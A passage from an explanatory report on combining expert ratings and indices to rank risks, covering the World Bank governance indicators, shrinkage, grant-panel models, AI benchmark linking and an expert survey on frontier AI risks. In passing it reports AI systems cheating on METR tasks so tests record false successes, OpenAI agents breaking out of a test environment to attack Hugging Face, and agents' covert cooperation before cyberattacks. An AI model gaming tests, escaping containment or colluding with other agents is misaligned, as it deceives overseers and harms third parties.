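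The ranking still depends on the class codes. B would overtake A if "high" meant a reading above 0.7 instead of above 0.4. With hundreds of hazards, the model could estimate that cutoff, but with six it remains a guess.

### The Worldwide Governance Indicators

The best-documented use of this model is the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which score and rank economies on six dimensions of governance, such as control of corruption, political stability and the rule of law. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Kaufmann and Kraay, 2024) describes the version that combined 35 sources covering 214 economies. Eleven of the sources are surveys of households or firms, and the rest are expert assessments. Their coverage is very uneven. For example, the Latinobarómetro survey covers 17 countries, while the security firm Crisis24 rates 205.

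The model is the straight line above, fitted separately for each dimension. The error has two parts. Experts or survey respondents may misjudge what they were asked about, and the question may capture only part of the dimension. For example, even a perfect measure of bribery among judges would miss other kinds of corruption.

α and β are necessary because sources use their scales differently. If nearly all countries have a g between −2 and 2, a source that uses its full range from 0 to 1 should have an α of about 0.5 and a β of about 0.25. But on one early survey with a scale from one to six, no country scored below 2.36.

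Sources that cover only one region or income group need separate treatment, because their average country is not the world's average country. The World Bank fits the model in two stages:

1. It uses only the sources that cover all regions and income levels, and estimates their α, β and σ by maximum likelihood. This gives a first estimate of g for each country.
2. For each remaining source, it regresses the source's scores on those first estimates, with a correction for the error in them. This gives the source's own α, β and σ.

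The final estimates use all the sources. Suppose a regional source gives three countries scores (y) of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and their first-stage estimates (g) are −1.0, −0.5 and 0. Without the correction, the fitted line is y = 0.6 + 0.4g. This line places a country that scores 0.4, the average for this source, half a standard deviation below the world average. Transparency International solves the same problem by imputing the ratings that a regional source would have given to other countries.

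Each estimate has a 90% interval of plus or minus 1.64 standard errors. Across all dimensions and years since 1996, these intervals do not overlap for 61% of country pairs. The share ranges from 52% for political stability to 70% for voice and accountability, partly because fewer sources measure stability. The usual test is whether a 90% interval for the difference between two countries excludes zero. If their standard errors are equal, non-overlap requires a gap about 1.4 times as large as that test does, so the usual test would probably separate more than 61% of pairs.

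Changes over time are much harder to detect. Only 0.2% of one-year changes and 13% of changes between 1996 and 2023 are large enough that the intervals do not overlap. In a yearly ranking based on similar evidence, most movements from one year to the next are probably noise.

In the first edition, which had fewer sources, Kaufmann and colleagues were more pessimistic. They found that a typical country's 90% interval was about as wide as the middle half of the distribution, and warned that precise rankings would be misleading. The intervals were this wide even though pairs of sources often had correlations of around 0.75. If three sources all have that correlation with each other, each has an error variance of 0.33, and the standard error of the combined estimate is √(1/10) = 0.32. The 90% interval therefore extends 0.52 on either side of the estimate, which for a country in the middle covers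 nearly 40% of a normal distribution.

### Treating classes as evenly spaced

Many of the governance sources are ordinal, but the World Bank's model treats them as continuous. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a Gallup survey question about how many cases of corruption there were among officials, with the answers "none", "a few", "many" and "a lot". They assume that the step from "a few" to "many" is as large as the step from "many" to "a lot", but admit that this may not be justified.

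They considered an ordered model but objected that it would force them to assume equal error variances for all sources. That assumption is needed if each country's level is treated as a separate unknown constant. But in the model they used, the levels come from a normal distribution, and three ordinal sources are then enough to estimate different variances, so the objection seems weaker than they suggest.

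The World Bank also tried a method that uses only order. For each pair of countries, it counted how many sources ranked one above the other and tested whether the split could be due to chance. For many countries, this test found no significant difference from any other country at the 10% level. Four sources would all agree by chance one time in eight, so a pair needs at least five unanimous sources to pass. Treating the classes as numbers makes the World Bank's estimates look much more precise, but some of that precision comes from the assumed spacing between classes rather than from what the experts reported.

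A straight line can also fail when a source covers an unusual group. Two broad sources gave Mexico middling scores for corruption, 55 out of 100 and 3 out of 6, while one that covered mostly developed countries gave it 1 out of 7. The experts may have been comparing Mexico with the richer countries on the list. Similarly, a panel that rates a moderate hazard alongside several catastrophic ones may give it a lower class than if it rated that hazard alone.

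Assuming that g is normally distributed seems to matter less, at least for the margins of error. Kaufmann and colleagues tried three other distributions, one bell-shaped, one skewed and one flat. The estimates changed, but the number of countries they could confidently place in each quarter of the distribution stayed almost the same.

### Do the estimated weights change the result?

Kaufmann and Kraay recalculated the indicators with equal weights for all sources. For 2023, the two versions had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 on each dimension, and they conclude that the choice of weights makes little difference.

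Countries can change rank substantially even when the two versions have a correlation of 0.97. If both versions follow a normal distribution, the typical difference between a country's two scores is √(2 × 0.03) = 0.24 standard deviations. Near the middle of a list of 214, where countries are closely packed, a difference of that size moves a country about 21 places. With a correlation of 0.99, it would still move about 12. For political stability, 24% of countries had an equal-weight score outside the 90% interval around their original score, and for the rule of law 17% did. The figure was below 5% for the other four dimensions. The check therefore supports using either version to sort countries into broad groups, but not to tell 100th place from 115th.

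It is also weak evidence about a ranking with two or three conflicting sources, because most countries have many sources that mostly agree, and weights matter least then. With a panel precision of 2 and an index precision of 1, A is ahead of B by 0.15. If both precisions are 1.5, B is ahead, with an estimate of 0.83 against 0.75 for A.

### The 2025 revision

The World Bank changed the model in December 2025. Until then, it had re-estimated every source's α, β and σ each year and set the world average to zero, so no score would have moved if every country had deteriorated equally. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a new version that keeps each source's parameters constant over time and lets the world average change. An item's estimate is now the average for that year plus the weighted sum of its readings' deviations from that average. The same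 change would suit any risk ranking repeated each year, because all the risks can get worse without changing order.

The revision also added a scale from 0 to 100. Its ends are two imaginary countries, one with the worst possible score and the other with the best possible score on every source with global coverage. A country's score is

100 × (g − g_worst) / (g_best − g_worst)

where each g is the model's estimate. This gives the numbers a fixed meaning, as min-max rescaling on the full scale does. But the pull towards the average affects the score. A country with only one source would usually fall well short of 100 even if that source gave it full marks.

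Three sources left the index and three joined it. Jiang and colleagues also report that leaving out any one source gives scores that correlate at 0.96 or higher with the full version. For sources that do not publish every year, the World Bank carries the last value forward. They find that without this step, the average standard errors for 2024 rise by 3–8%, depending on the dimension, but the scores barely change except for a few countries with very few sources.

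### How shrinkage can bury a severe risk

In the six-hazard table, F's only reading is 1.2, but its estimate is 0.80 because the model pulls it towards the average of 0, an effect called shrinkage. When a hazard has a single source, its estimate is the reading times p/(1 + p), where p is the source's precision. The estimate is 91% of the reading when p is 10, half when p is 1, and a fifth when p is 0.25.

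Shrinkage usually improves estimates. A source with a precision of 0.25 has errors with a standard deviation of 2, twice the spread of the hazards, so most of its extreme readings are mistakes. *Consistency of Ranking Estimators* (Kenney, 2019) notes that ranking by raw readings puts many of these false positives near the top. Ranking by statistical significance instead favours the items with the most data and can neglect much larger ones that have few measurements.

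But shrinkage can also rank them too low. Suppose a seventh hazard, G, has no rating and no index value, only a crude early test with a precision of 0.25. The test gives 3.0, the highest reading from any source for any hazard. The model's estimate is 0.60 with a standard error of 0.89, so G ranks fourth, behind A, F and B. That is the right decision if the reading is a fluke, but if the reading is correct, the worst hazard on the list ranks fourth because nobody has measured it properly.

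The pull also depends on the assumed distribution of g. A normal distribution treats a hazard five standard deviations above the average as practically impossible, so the model attributes most of an extreme reading to error unless the source is very precise. Kenney shows that an assumed distribution with tails that are too thin can outweigh the data, and the ranking can stay wrong even as measurements improve. A normal distribution meets his conditions when the errors are also normal, but his guarantee applies when measurement errors shrink towards zero, so it offers little assurance for a hazard with one crude test. For risks where a few disasters may be far larger than all the others, a distribution with heavier tails seems safer.

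### Ranking by estimate, expected rank or threshold

The model gives each hazard a distribution of possible levels, which can be turned into a ranking in more than one way. Ranking by the estimate of g maximises the expected total risk of the hazards at the top. This suits a decision-maker who can address a fixed number of risks and cares equally about every unit of risk removed.

Expected rank instead uses the probability that each item exceeds each of the others. For item i it is

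1 + the sum, over all other items k, of the probability that k's level is at least as high as i's

The third option is to rank items by the chance that their level exceeds a threshold, such as the point at which a hazard would overwhelm the emergency services. The table shows the results of all three options for the original six hazards, with a threshold of 1.5 for the third.

| Hazard | Estimate of g | Expected rank | Chance that g exceeds 1.5 |
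|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 2.5 | 8.1% |
| F | 0.80 | 2.6 | 11.3% |
| B | 0.65 | 3.0 | 4.5% |
| E | 0.27 | 4.1 | 1.6% |
| C | 0.25 | 4.2 | 0.6% |
| D | 0.05 | 4.7 | 0.2% |

A and F tie on the estimate, but F's is more uncertain. Expected rank puts A slightly ahead because this uncertainty pulls F's rank towards the middle of the list. The threshold puts F ahead because its wider distribution has more area above 1.5. When G is added, it comes fourth by both estimate and expected rank but first by threshold, with a 16% chance of exceeding 1.5. Expected rank therefore does not solve the problem of a severe but poorly measured risk.

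Using a threshold can rank a hazard higher because little is known about it. A hazard nobody knows anything about has an estimate of 0 and a standard error of 1, so its chance of exceeding 1.5 is 6.7%. It would rank above B, which is above average on both of its sources. This ranking is useful for deciding what to measure next, because a cheap test could rule the unknown hazard out, but it is less useful for deciding where to spend money on prevention. The ranking also changes with the threshold, so whoever chooses the method should set the threshold before seeing the results.

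### A test on research grants

The Swiss National Science Foundation faced a similar problem in choosing research to fund. Its panel members score proposals from 1 (poor) to 6 (outstanding), but some are stricter than others and some miss votes. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) fits a model with a hidden quality for each proposal and a strictness term for each panel member, then orders the proposals by expected rank. It tries both a continuous version, which treats the scores as evenly spaced, and an ordinal version, which estimates the cut-points between scores.

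The models were tested on simulated data with a known true order. In each of 500 runs, ten panel members scored 50 proposals, with up to 100 of the 500 scores missing at random. The table shows the average squared error in rank and its square root, which is easier to interpret.

| Method | Squared error | Typical error in places |
|---|---|---|
| simple average of scores | 4.310 | 2.08 |
| continuous model | 3.715 | 1.93 |
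| ordinal model | 3.807 | 1.95 |
| continuous model, error size varies by proposal | 3.810 | 1.95 |
| ordinal model, error size varies by proposal | 3.517 | 1.88 |

All four models beat the average, but the gain is at most a fifth of a place on a list of 50. Most proposals have nine or ten scores, so averaging already removes much of the noise. The gain might be larger with fewer raters or more erratic ones.

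Heyard and colleagues recommend the simple continuous model because it did slightly better than the simple ordinal one and has fewer parameters to estimate. However, the simulation favoured the continuous model, because the cut-points that generated the scores were exactly half a unit apart, so its assumption of even spacing was close to true. A panel that uses "low, moderate, high, critical", modelled on the avalanche scale, would violate that assumption badly. The result is fair evidence that estimating cut-points adds little when a scale has six evenly spaced grades, but it provides almost no evidence about scales with unevenly spaced grades.

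The method used to draw the funding cut-off could be useful for risks. It gives each proposal a 50% interval around its expected rank and flags those whose interval overlaps the funding line. In the medicine panel, which had money for seven of fourteen fellowships, it would fund five proposals, reject five and choose two of the remaining four by lottery. A risk agency would presumably prefer to study the borderline cases further rather than use a lottery. The 50% level was a political choice, meant to keep the lottery small, and a 90% interval would put more proposals into it.

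### Linking tests that different AI systems took

AI benchmarks have the same coverage problem, with AI systems as the items. Each benchmark tends to be too hard for older systems and too easy for newer ones, so few systems from different years have taken the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits a single model to 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI updates as new scores arrive, uses the same approach on a different numerical scale.

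Their model predicts a system's score on a benchmark as

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A system whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The curve flattens near 0% and 100%, where a straight line would go on predicting the same gain from each extra unit of capability.

A statistical model can compare two systems that share no benchmark if a third system was tested on both of their benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. On the first, system X scores 50% and system Y scores 73%, so Y is one unit more capable than X. On the second, Y scores 50% and system Z scores 73%, so Z is one unit above Y and two units above X. X and Z can be compared only through Y, so errors in Y's two scores carry over to the comparison. Ho and colleagues excluded systems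 with scores on three or fewer benchmarks to strengthen these indirect comparisons.

As with g, the units are arbitrary. The researchers fix them by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the first version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65. The model would predict WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93% for them. The gap is small because the test is easy, and it would be much larger on harder tests.

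The difficulty of a new benchmark is uncertain if nearly every system fails it, for the same reason that a cut-point is uncertain when a panel rarely uses a class. The scores show that the benchmark is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their model probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

They compared the capabilities with a separate measure, the length of task a system can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. The capabilities explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, while the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare was 62%. Combining benchmarks therefore seems to capture information that most single benchmarks miss, although a few single benchmarks explained more of the variation on smaller samples.

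The largest simplification is giving each system one number for capability, which the researchers acknowledge is not strictly true. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. This simplification would be more serious in a risk ranking, because a system's skill at hacking may be well above or below what its overall capability suggests. An analyst would need a separate hidden variable for each kind of harm, and enough relevant tests to estimate each one.

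## What ratings and indices exist for frontier AI risks?

Many ratings and indices exist for frontier AI, but few of them describe the same items. The most detailed ratings come from experts who judged 24 kinds of risk. Developers also sort their own AI systems into ordered classes, and testing bodies give those systems numerical scores. A system's score can serve as an index for a risk only if someone works out which risk it relates to, and some risks have no suitable score.

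### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues ran their survey as a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers between rounds. The 272 experts, from 37 countries, gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and November they saw charts of the group's answers, along with the reasons people had given, and could change their own ratings. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

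Each expert rated only the risks in areas where they claimed expertise, about eight of the 24 on average. The number of raters therefore ranges from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

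These answers contain the probabilities that a single label leaves out. An expert who gives the five levels 5, 15, 30, 30 and 20 points thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, and has a mean severity of

0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.45

Experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add nothing new to reduce AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual.

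| Risk | Experts in the area | Mean severity (1–5) | Probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

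"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and hacking, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or a system with goals of its own. "Competitive dynamics" refers to a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "Power centralization" refers to a few groups gaining most of the power and benefits from AI, and "false information" refers to errors that AI systems spread without anyone intending it.

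All five intervals overlap. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, only two of the ten pairwise differences in the probability of catastrophe are distinguishable from zero, those that place dangerous capabilities and weapons above false information. The survey results don't establish an order among the first four risks on this measure.

The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts. They don't account for errors that most of the experts share. For example, people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues also point out that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01–0.35%, though with a much stricter definition of catastrophe (800 million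 deaths in one tournament, instead of one million).

A mistake that inflates every probability by the same proportion would leave the ranking unchanged. Using a different group of experts for each risk matters more. If weapons specialists are more easily alarmed than misinformation specialists, weapons risks will rank too high. The data are public and most experts rated several risks, so an analyst could fit a strictness term for each expert, as the Swiss grant model does for panel members. That would correct for experts who rate everything high, but not for those who overrate only their own field.

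The averages also hide disagreement. An average of 21% could mean that every expert said about 21%, or that a third said 50% and the rest said 6% to 7%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes.

### How the order changes with the measure

The risk from weapons and cyberattacks has the same mean severity as competitive dynamics, but its probability of catastrophe is 4.4 percentage points higher. Mean severity equals 1 plus the probabilities of reaching at least minor, at least substantial, at least severe, and catastrophic. Since the means are equal, competitive dynamics must have a higher probability of reaching at least one of the lower levels. Neither risk stochastically dominates the other, so their order depends on the numbers assigned to the levels.

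Mean severity uses evenly spaced codes from 1 to 5. If "catastrophic" were coded as 6, weapons would score 3.70 and competitive dynamics 3.66. Weapons score higher if the code for "catastrophic" is above 5, and competitive dynamics score higher if it is between 4 and 5.

The survey's definitions suggest that the step from severe to catastrophic should be larger than the others, at least for financial losses. Severe covers losses of $100 million to $10 billion, and catastrophic covers $100 billion to $10 trillion or more. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of these ranges are $1 billion and $1 trillion, which differ by a factor of 1,000, while the step from substantial to severe is a factor of 100. With $1 trillion as the typical catastrophic loss, the expected loss is about $210 billion for weapons and $166 billion for competitive dynamics. The other four levels together add less than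 $1 billion to either figure, so ranking the risks by expected financial loss amounts to ranking them by their probability of catastrophe.

A third measure ranks the risks differently. All 272 experts saw the full list of 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralization (23.5%), deliberate disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities, which tied at 21.6%. If every expert had chosen three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5% of them. Competitive dynamics and false information are both among the five most severe risks but not among the top five concerns.

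The largest mismatch that Saeri and colleagues discuss is overreliance on AI, which ranked eighth by concern and twentieth by severity. They suggest that some risks stand out more to people outside the field, or that experts care about things the severity levels don't capture. The two groups of raters also differed, since 161 of the 272 claimed no expertise in overreliance but could still choose it as a concern. A count of top concerns is also a weak basis for the lower part of a ranking, because a risk that every expert placed fourth would get no votes.

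The ranking also depends on the scenario. With pragmatic mitigations, the probability of catastrophe falls to 12% each for dangerous capabilities and weapons, 11% for power centralization and 7% for competitive dynamics. Environmental harm (12%, rated by only 34 experts) and inequality and unemployment (11%) are then among the five risks still above 10%. The comparison between scenarios is rough, because the survey described the mitigations in a single sentence and experts may have imagined quite different policies. Still, a government that expects to act on AI risks should not base its ranking on the business-as-usual figures.

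### What counts as severe

The survey defines each level for ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, damage to democracy and loss of privacy. In the definitions for financial loss and property damage, severe ends at $10 billion and catastrophic begins at $100 billion, so losses between those amounts belong to neither level.

The gap dates from a pilot test with six experts. The catastrophic class originally began at $10 billion in losses, but some risks already cause more damage than that each year, so Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold and left the class below unchanged. An expert who expects a $50 billion loss has to round it up or down. The choice changes the severity code by one, but it changes the loss by a factor of a thousand if an analyst uses the middle values above.

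The definitions for deaths have no gap, but their classes are much wider. Substantial harm means 1 to 99 casualties, and severe harm means 100 to a million deaths. Comparing the two columns gives an implied value per death, which falls from about $1 million at the top of the substantial class (99 deaths or $100 million) to $10,000 at the top of the severe class (a million deaths or $10 billion).

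Comparisons with less tangible harms are even harder to defend. A privacy breach that affects more than a million people counts as severe, so a leaked customer database can get the same rating as an attack that kills 500,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors may not be equivalent and say that agreeing on a better scale would take a separate Delphi study. Until someone does one, the ratings are more trustworthy for comparing risks that cause the same kind of harm, such as two that could kill many people, than for comparing weapons risks with privacy risks.

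Two of the most severe risks also overlap. If an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon, the harm falls under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, so a ranking that lists them separately counts it twice. The welfare of AI systems fits none of the definitions well, because none of the ten kinds of harm includes harm to an AI. Experts were told to adapt the definitions for human and civil rights where appropriate, but their comments showed they found this difficult. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their charts and warned against reading its low scores as a judgement that it is unimportant. A combined ranking should leave its rating blank rather than use the low scores.

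### Developers' capability levels

Developers sort their AI systems into ordered classes to decide which safeguards each one needs. OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of dangerous capability it tracks, which creates an ordinal scale with three classes (below High, High and Critical). Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

These levels often appear as limits instead of definite ratings. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as High for biological and chemical risks, which it called a precaution. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* quotes the company as saying that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, which is the threshold for High. The true class could have been High or lower, and the company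 chose the safeguards for High.

On a set of ten difficult biology questions, ChatGPT agent got four right, compared with 1.5 for o3, an earlier model. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for the share ChatGPT agent would get right on similar questions runs from 12% to 74%.

The Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, a later model, might be its first to reach the next threshold, Critical, for cyber capabilities. The company could not rule out Critical but had not confirmed it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company placed Astra at Critical on 1 September. Recording the August statement as a Critical rating would have been unjustified at the time, even though it turned out to be correct.

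A latent-variable model can use a limit without treating it as a rating. In the earlier ordered probit example, a hazard with a true level of 1.2 had a 50% chance of being rated high and a 34% chance of being rated critical. If a statement leaves both classes open, the model uses the sum, 84%. If the analyst enters the same statement as a critical rating, the model uses 34%, which pushes its estimate of the true level upward. Without a model, the analyst can rank the items twice, once with each possible class, and report both ranks.

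In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. This sets only an upper limit on the system's level, because a system just short of the threshold would get the same verdict as one far below it.

Different companies' risk levels don't correspond to each other. OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on how much a system helps a novice, while Anthropic's CB-2 concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. A system that taught beginners to make a known pathogen but couldn't help anyone design a new one could be at High but below CB-2. Even within one company, High for biology and High for cyber may not represent the same expected harm.

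A statistical model would need separate cut-points for each company and each kind of capability. Relating one company's cut-points to another's would normally require systems that both had rated, but each company rates only its own. Scores from independent tests could provide the link, since testers often run the same tests on both companies' systems.

### Safety frameworks without numbers

The documents that define these levels could in principle supply the missing quantities. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Among other things, they looked for a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. For example,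 a company that promised to keep the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack with 1,000 deaths below one in 10,000 would have given outsiders a threshold they could compare with the expert survey.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. According to Stelling and colleagues, the thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. An analyst converting the levels into expected harm would therefore have to choose most of the numbers.

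Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so a good part of the shortfall is not due to the difficulty of the subject. However, nobody seems to have worked out how to measure the risk yet, as even this hypothetical company would score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, compared with 75% on governance.

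Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. They acknowledge that the scoring involves subjective judgement, though they publish a reason for each of the 780 scores. The results rank companies, as do the grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), so they do not belong in a list of risks.

### Measures of what systems can do

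METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each system's time horizon, which is the length of task that the system completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. A system with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, a larger share of shorter tasks and a smaller share of longer ones.

A model's estimated time horizon can depend heavily on scoring choices, which a single figure doesn't show. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how cheating is scored. Cheating here means getting the test to record a success without doing the task as intended.

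Suppose a system makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, succeeding honestly in four, failing in three and cheating in three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40%, so its 50% horizon must be shorter than these tasks. If the cheating attempts are excluded, the rate is 4/7, or 57%, and if they count as successes, it is 70%. In both cases the horizon must be longer than these tasks. When success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, a change of this size can shift the horizon a long way.

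METR has also warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so only the 11.3-hour estimate is within the range it trusts. That figure should still have a note in a risk ranking. Counting cheating as failure is a sensible way to measure useful ability, but it also lowers a system's score for behaviour that many people would consider a reason to worry about it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI systems on a narrower ability, hacking, with tasks that include multi-step attacks on simulated networks. The results are directly relevant to the cyber half of weapons and cyberattacks, but turning them into a level of risk would still require a scenario like the one in Murray and colleagues' cyber pilot. General measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index are less directly related to any single harm.

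### Measures of what systems refuse to do

Safety indices measure whether a system helps people who ask it for something harmful. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduced one on 1 December 2026. It combines five evaluations, four of them adapted from public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench). The company developed the fifth to check whether a system still refuses when users try common tricks to get around its safeguards.

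A system that refused every request would do very well on a test made only of harmful requests. The index therefore also includes similar but harmless requests and rewards systems for answering them. FORTRESS, from Scale Labs, uses the same approach and pairs every malicious prompt with a harmless one. The index's final score is a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals.

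How much more weight can decide which system looks safer. Suppose one system refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while another refuses 80% and answers 95%. With a weight of w on refusals, the scores are

- 0.95w + 0.60(1 − w) for the first system
- 0.80w + 0.95(1 − w) for the second

The first system scores higher only if w, the weight on refusals, is above 0.70. If refusals count twice as much as answers, w is 0.67 and the second system scores 0.85 to the first's 0.83, although the second complies with four times as many harmful requests.

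Penalizing a system for failing to answer harmless questions may be reasonable for a business that wants a useful product, but it is wrong for ranking risk, because such failures are annoying but seldom dangerous. An analyst building a risk index would do better to use only the rate at which a system refuses harmful requests. Even then, refusals measure only part of the risk, because a weak system that agrees to help with cyberattacks may be less dangerous than a strong one that agrees half as often.

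The choice of harms also limits what the index can stand in for. Artificial Analysis began with harms that almost everybody condemns, such as child abuse material and help with weapons, and left out areas where the right response is a matter of judgement, such as bias and manipulation. The index launched alongside a list of risks that NVIDIA and Microsoft developed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), this list is now part of the index. The list's five broad areas are cybersecurity, data protection, content, human–AI interaction and bias. These areas suit a company choosing a model, but they do not cover races between developers or the distribution of power.

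Test conditions also differ between systems. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the developer's own service, with whatever safeguards the developer has added. It tests open-weight models, which anyone can download, without safety classifiers, because a determined user could leave those out. This fairly compares what such a user would face, but it makes a proprietary model's score depend partly on filters outside the model, so the score would no longer apply if someone stole the model.

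Refusal tests show only how a system responds to harmful requests. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on a tracker, released at about the same time, of how systems behave as autonomous agents. Results differed widely between leading models, and open-weight models did worst. The tracker is closer to the survey's category of misaligned AI, which is not one of the survey's five most severe risks, but it is also relevant to dangerous capabilities.

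### Which risks have an index?

The table matches the five most severe risks in the survey with these measures.

| Risk | Measures that bear on it | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | METR time horizons; UK AI Security Institute cyber tests; tests of autonomous behaviour | most persuasion and political strategy; the resulting harm |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | UK AI Security Institute cyber tests; refusal tests such as FORTRESS | the number and skill of attackers; the damage; weapons programmes run by states |
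| False information | factuality tests | how many people believe the errors and what they do as a result |
| Power centralization | none | – |
| Competitive dynamics | none | – |

The factuality tests in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* include the HHEM leaderboard and AA-Omniscience. HHEM measures how often a system adds unsupported claims when it summarises a document, and AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers to factual questions. Both fit the survey's definition of false information fairly well, because it covers unintended errors but not deliberate propaganda. But the harm can grow even as a system's error rate falls, if many more people rely on the system.

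Stanford HAI adds that no standardised data exist for tracking fairness, privacy and explainability over time. The gaps therefore extend beyond the five most severe risks.

Power centralization and competitive dynamics lack an index because no test of an AI system could measure how power is distributed or how hard companies are racing. These are facts about companies, governments and markets. Hazards E and F also lack a score, but a laboratory could have tested them in the same way as the others.

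The experts rated the two risks without an index about as likely to cause a catastrophe as the three with one, with average probabilities of 17.3% and 18.4% respectively. Counting a missing index as zero would rank both risks lower simply because they can't be measured by giving a model a set of questions.

An analyst could try to build substitutes. For power centralization, one candidate is the sum of firms' squared market shares, which competition authorities use to measure concentration. Four firms with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% score 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, while four equal firms score 0.25. Applied to AI revenue or computing power, this measure would track one part of the risk but miss how the benefits are shared outside the industry, which the survey's definition also includes.

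Companies' safety frameworks offer some evidence about competitive dynamics. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, and that several judge their own risks relative to those of competitors, which could lead them all to lower their standards together. Counting the weakened commitments each year would give a rough index of competitive pressure. The count could mislead, though, because a company may also drop a commitment after learning that it did nothing for safety, and outsiders can't easily tell why without a published explanation.

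Ratings and indices are also hard to match because they date from different times. The experts gave their last ratings in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The newest safety index dates from December 2026. If the ratings and the index disagree about cyberattacks, the reason may be that the experts answered before the evidence changed. A new survey round limited to the risks where the indices have moved most would take far less work than repeating all 24.

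## What can be inferred when developers choose what to report?

An AI developer decides whether to run a test, sees the result before anyone else, and then decides whether and how to publish it. Missing results are therefore likely to be missing not at random. By contrast, a gap left because a laboratory couldn't afford a test may have nothing to do with the hazard's risk. A reader can still learn something from a result missing from a developer's reports, but how much depends on why the developer didn't report it.

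### Four kinds of selection

Developers can be selective about which systems to test, which tests to run on them, which results to publish, and which scoring rule or test set-up to quote.

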